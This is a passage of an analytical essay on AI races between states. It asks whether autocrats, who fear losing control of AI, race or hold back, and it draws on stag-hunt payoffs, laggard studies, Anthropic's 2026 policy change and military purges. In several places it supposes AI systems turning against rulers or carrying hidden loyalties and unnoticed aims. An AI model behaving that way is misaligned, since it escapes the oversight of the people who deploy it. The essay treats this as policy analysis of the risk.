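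The ruler's best choice also depends on what happens to a reckless rival. Suppose the rival loses control of its own AI in one in five of its victories, leaving the ruler unharmed. Then even if every other defeat were fatal, the ruler would survive about 47 percent of the time by being careful and 46 percent by hurrying. But if the rival's AI could destroy his country too, as in most race models, he couldn't count on surviving the rival's mistake.

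These calculations assume that a ruler thinks AI could turn against him. If he sees it only as a powerful weapon, he will judge the risk of losing control to be near zero and race like anyone else.

### Followers who can copy

A follower may not need to cut back on safety to stay close to the leader, because he can copy much of what the leader does. By one measure, the best Chinese models are about three months behind the best American ones. A ruler in that position could let others take the risks of going first, watch what goes wrong and spend his effort on control.

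Research on laggards gives this argument some support. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which models when states deploy technologies before learning to make them safe, finds that a laggard facing a moderately hostile rival doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up. If rivalry is intense and the laggard is close behind, it may cut corners. *The IAEA Solution* describes a bargain in which the leader shares other discoveries and the laggard agrees to leave one kind of technology alone. A laggard that copies without permission gets some of the same benefits without making that promise.

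*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) also reports evidence against the idea of a cautious follower. Participants who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development. They also responded to their opponents' earlier actions. The participants weren't risking their lives or their governments, so the results are better evidence of how people react to falling behind than of how rulers would weigh the risk of a coup.

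In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing pattern, the follower always races too. In their model, only the most advanced AI is dangerous, so a firm that is merely catching up adds no risk. But a less advanced system could still betray a ruler, so he has a reason to be careful even in second place, which their model leaves out.

Copying won't help the follower much if three months is enough to decide the race. A copied system could also carry flaws or hidden loyalties that the follower's engineers don't know how to find.

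### Restraint without a prisoner's dilemma

Many people describe an AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was giving his own views, thinks it may be closer to a stag hunt, in which each side wants to hold back if the other does.

In his example, the chance of human extinction is 50 percent if your country alone rushes to build superintelligence, 60 percent if only your competitor does, and 10 percent if neither rushes. Suppose that a surviving world is worth 100 to you if you lead it, 40 if your competitor leads it and 70 if neither dominates. If your competitor holds back, your expected payoff is 63 for holding back and 50 for rushing. If your competitor rushes, it is 16 for holding back and about 33 for rushing too, assuming each side is equally likely to be first. Your best choice is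 therefore to do whatever you expect your competitor to do, and a false belief that it will rush can start a race that neither side wanted.

Carlsmith warns that this can fail if one side doesn't believe in the danger, because that side will rush regardless. He also distinguishes "burning a lead", when a leader slows down without falling behind, from dropping out and letting others pass. A country with a three-month lead can delay by at most three months before it falls behind.

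He worries that restraint could let authoritarian states catch up with democracies. If autocrats have personal reasons to fear losing control of AI, they may be more willing to hold back than this worry implies. But states would find it hard to check one another's research into better algorithms, because it doesn't require conspicuous new data centres. An autocrat could sign an agreement and keep a secret programme going, and he might suspect his rivals of doing the same.

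States sometimes give up useful technologies without an agreement. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, points out that countries barely pursue human cloning or genetic modification of people, though these could make them more competitive. China imprisoned a scientist who edited babies' genes. But no government expected either technology to decide a war within a few years.

AI companies have found it difficult to hold back alone. Anthropic's original safety policy, published in 2023, committed it to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. In February 2026 the company dropped this unilateral commitment. It argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (Shapero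 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that a board member defended the change as allowing more flexible responses. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, wrote that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its word, and that some now considered AI companies' safety promises worthless. Anthropic's head, Amodei, has since asked for binding regulation modelled on aviation. In UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, the political scientist Ethan Bueno de Mesquita says that firms may want common rules because these reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety. Unlike a company, which can ask its government to restrain competitors, a ruler has no higher authority that can restrain rival states.

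### Survival, prestige and growth

The effect of rivalry on a ruler's caution should depend on what he would lose by coming second. Emery-Xu and colleagues explain that enmity can be high because two states are already bitter rivals or because losing would badly damage a state's security. A ruler might hate a rival state and still be quite safe if it won the race.

The Space Race was partly a competition for prestige. The United States spent more than 4 percent of its federal budget on its space agency from 1964 to 1966, so states will pay a lot for prestige. But giving up control of his army or his AI might make a ruler easier to overthrow, which spending money doesn't do. In the table above, a ruler with a 95 percent chance of surviving defeat does much better by being careful.

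The history of armies suggests that rulers loosen control only under a threat to survival, and then only over selected units. Saddam Hussein loosened control over the Republican Guard after Iran took Faw, whereas Xi Jinping, whose rivalry with the United States is less immediate, has continued his purges. These are only a few cases, and Stalin purged his officers despite serious foreign threats.

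Competition for economic growth is harder to classify. Concern about growth seems to have helped loosen China's chatbot rules, though the government gave up little control. Leaders may also see a weak economy as a threat to their rule, since unemployment can lead to protests.

### A prediction of two sets of rules

These arguments imply that if an autocrat comes to believe a rival's AI threatens his survival, he will keep strict rules for public systems but exempt strategic programmes, such as military AI and the development of his country's most capable models. Nobody has yet tested this prediction.

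Strict rules suit public chatbots because content control reduces their capability only slightly by ordinary tests, and a chatbot's refusal to discuss Tiananmen doesn't weaken the country's defences. In a strategic programme, each loss of capability could increase the danger from abroad, so the ruler has more to gain from exempting it from those rules.

The exemptions would leave the autocrat's most powerful systems under the weakest restrictions. To reduce the danger, he might give strategic AI to relatives or proven loyalists and watch the engineers closely. This would help against a disloyal engineer, but not against an AI system with aims nobody had noticed.

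China's published rules, which mostly leave out the state's own systems, already fit the prediction a little. This is weak evidence, because a government that cared only about censorship would write similar rules, and democracies also often exempt their armed forces from civilian regulations.

The timing of exemptions and who received them would be better evidence. The prediction would gain support if a ruler granted exemptions after a frightening setback, gave them first to the people closest to him and withdrew them once the danger had passed, as Saddam apparently did with the Guard. It would lose support if a ruler kept the tightest restrictions on his strategic systems while he believed he was losing a race that could end his rule, or if he loosened control just as readily for prestige.
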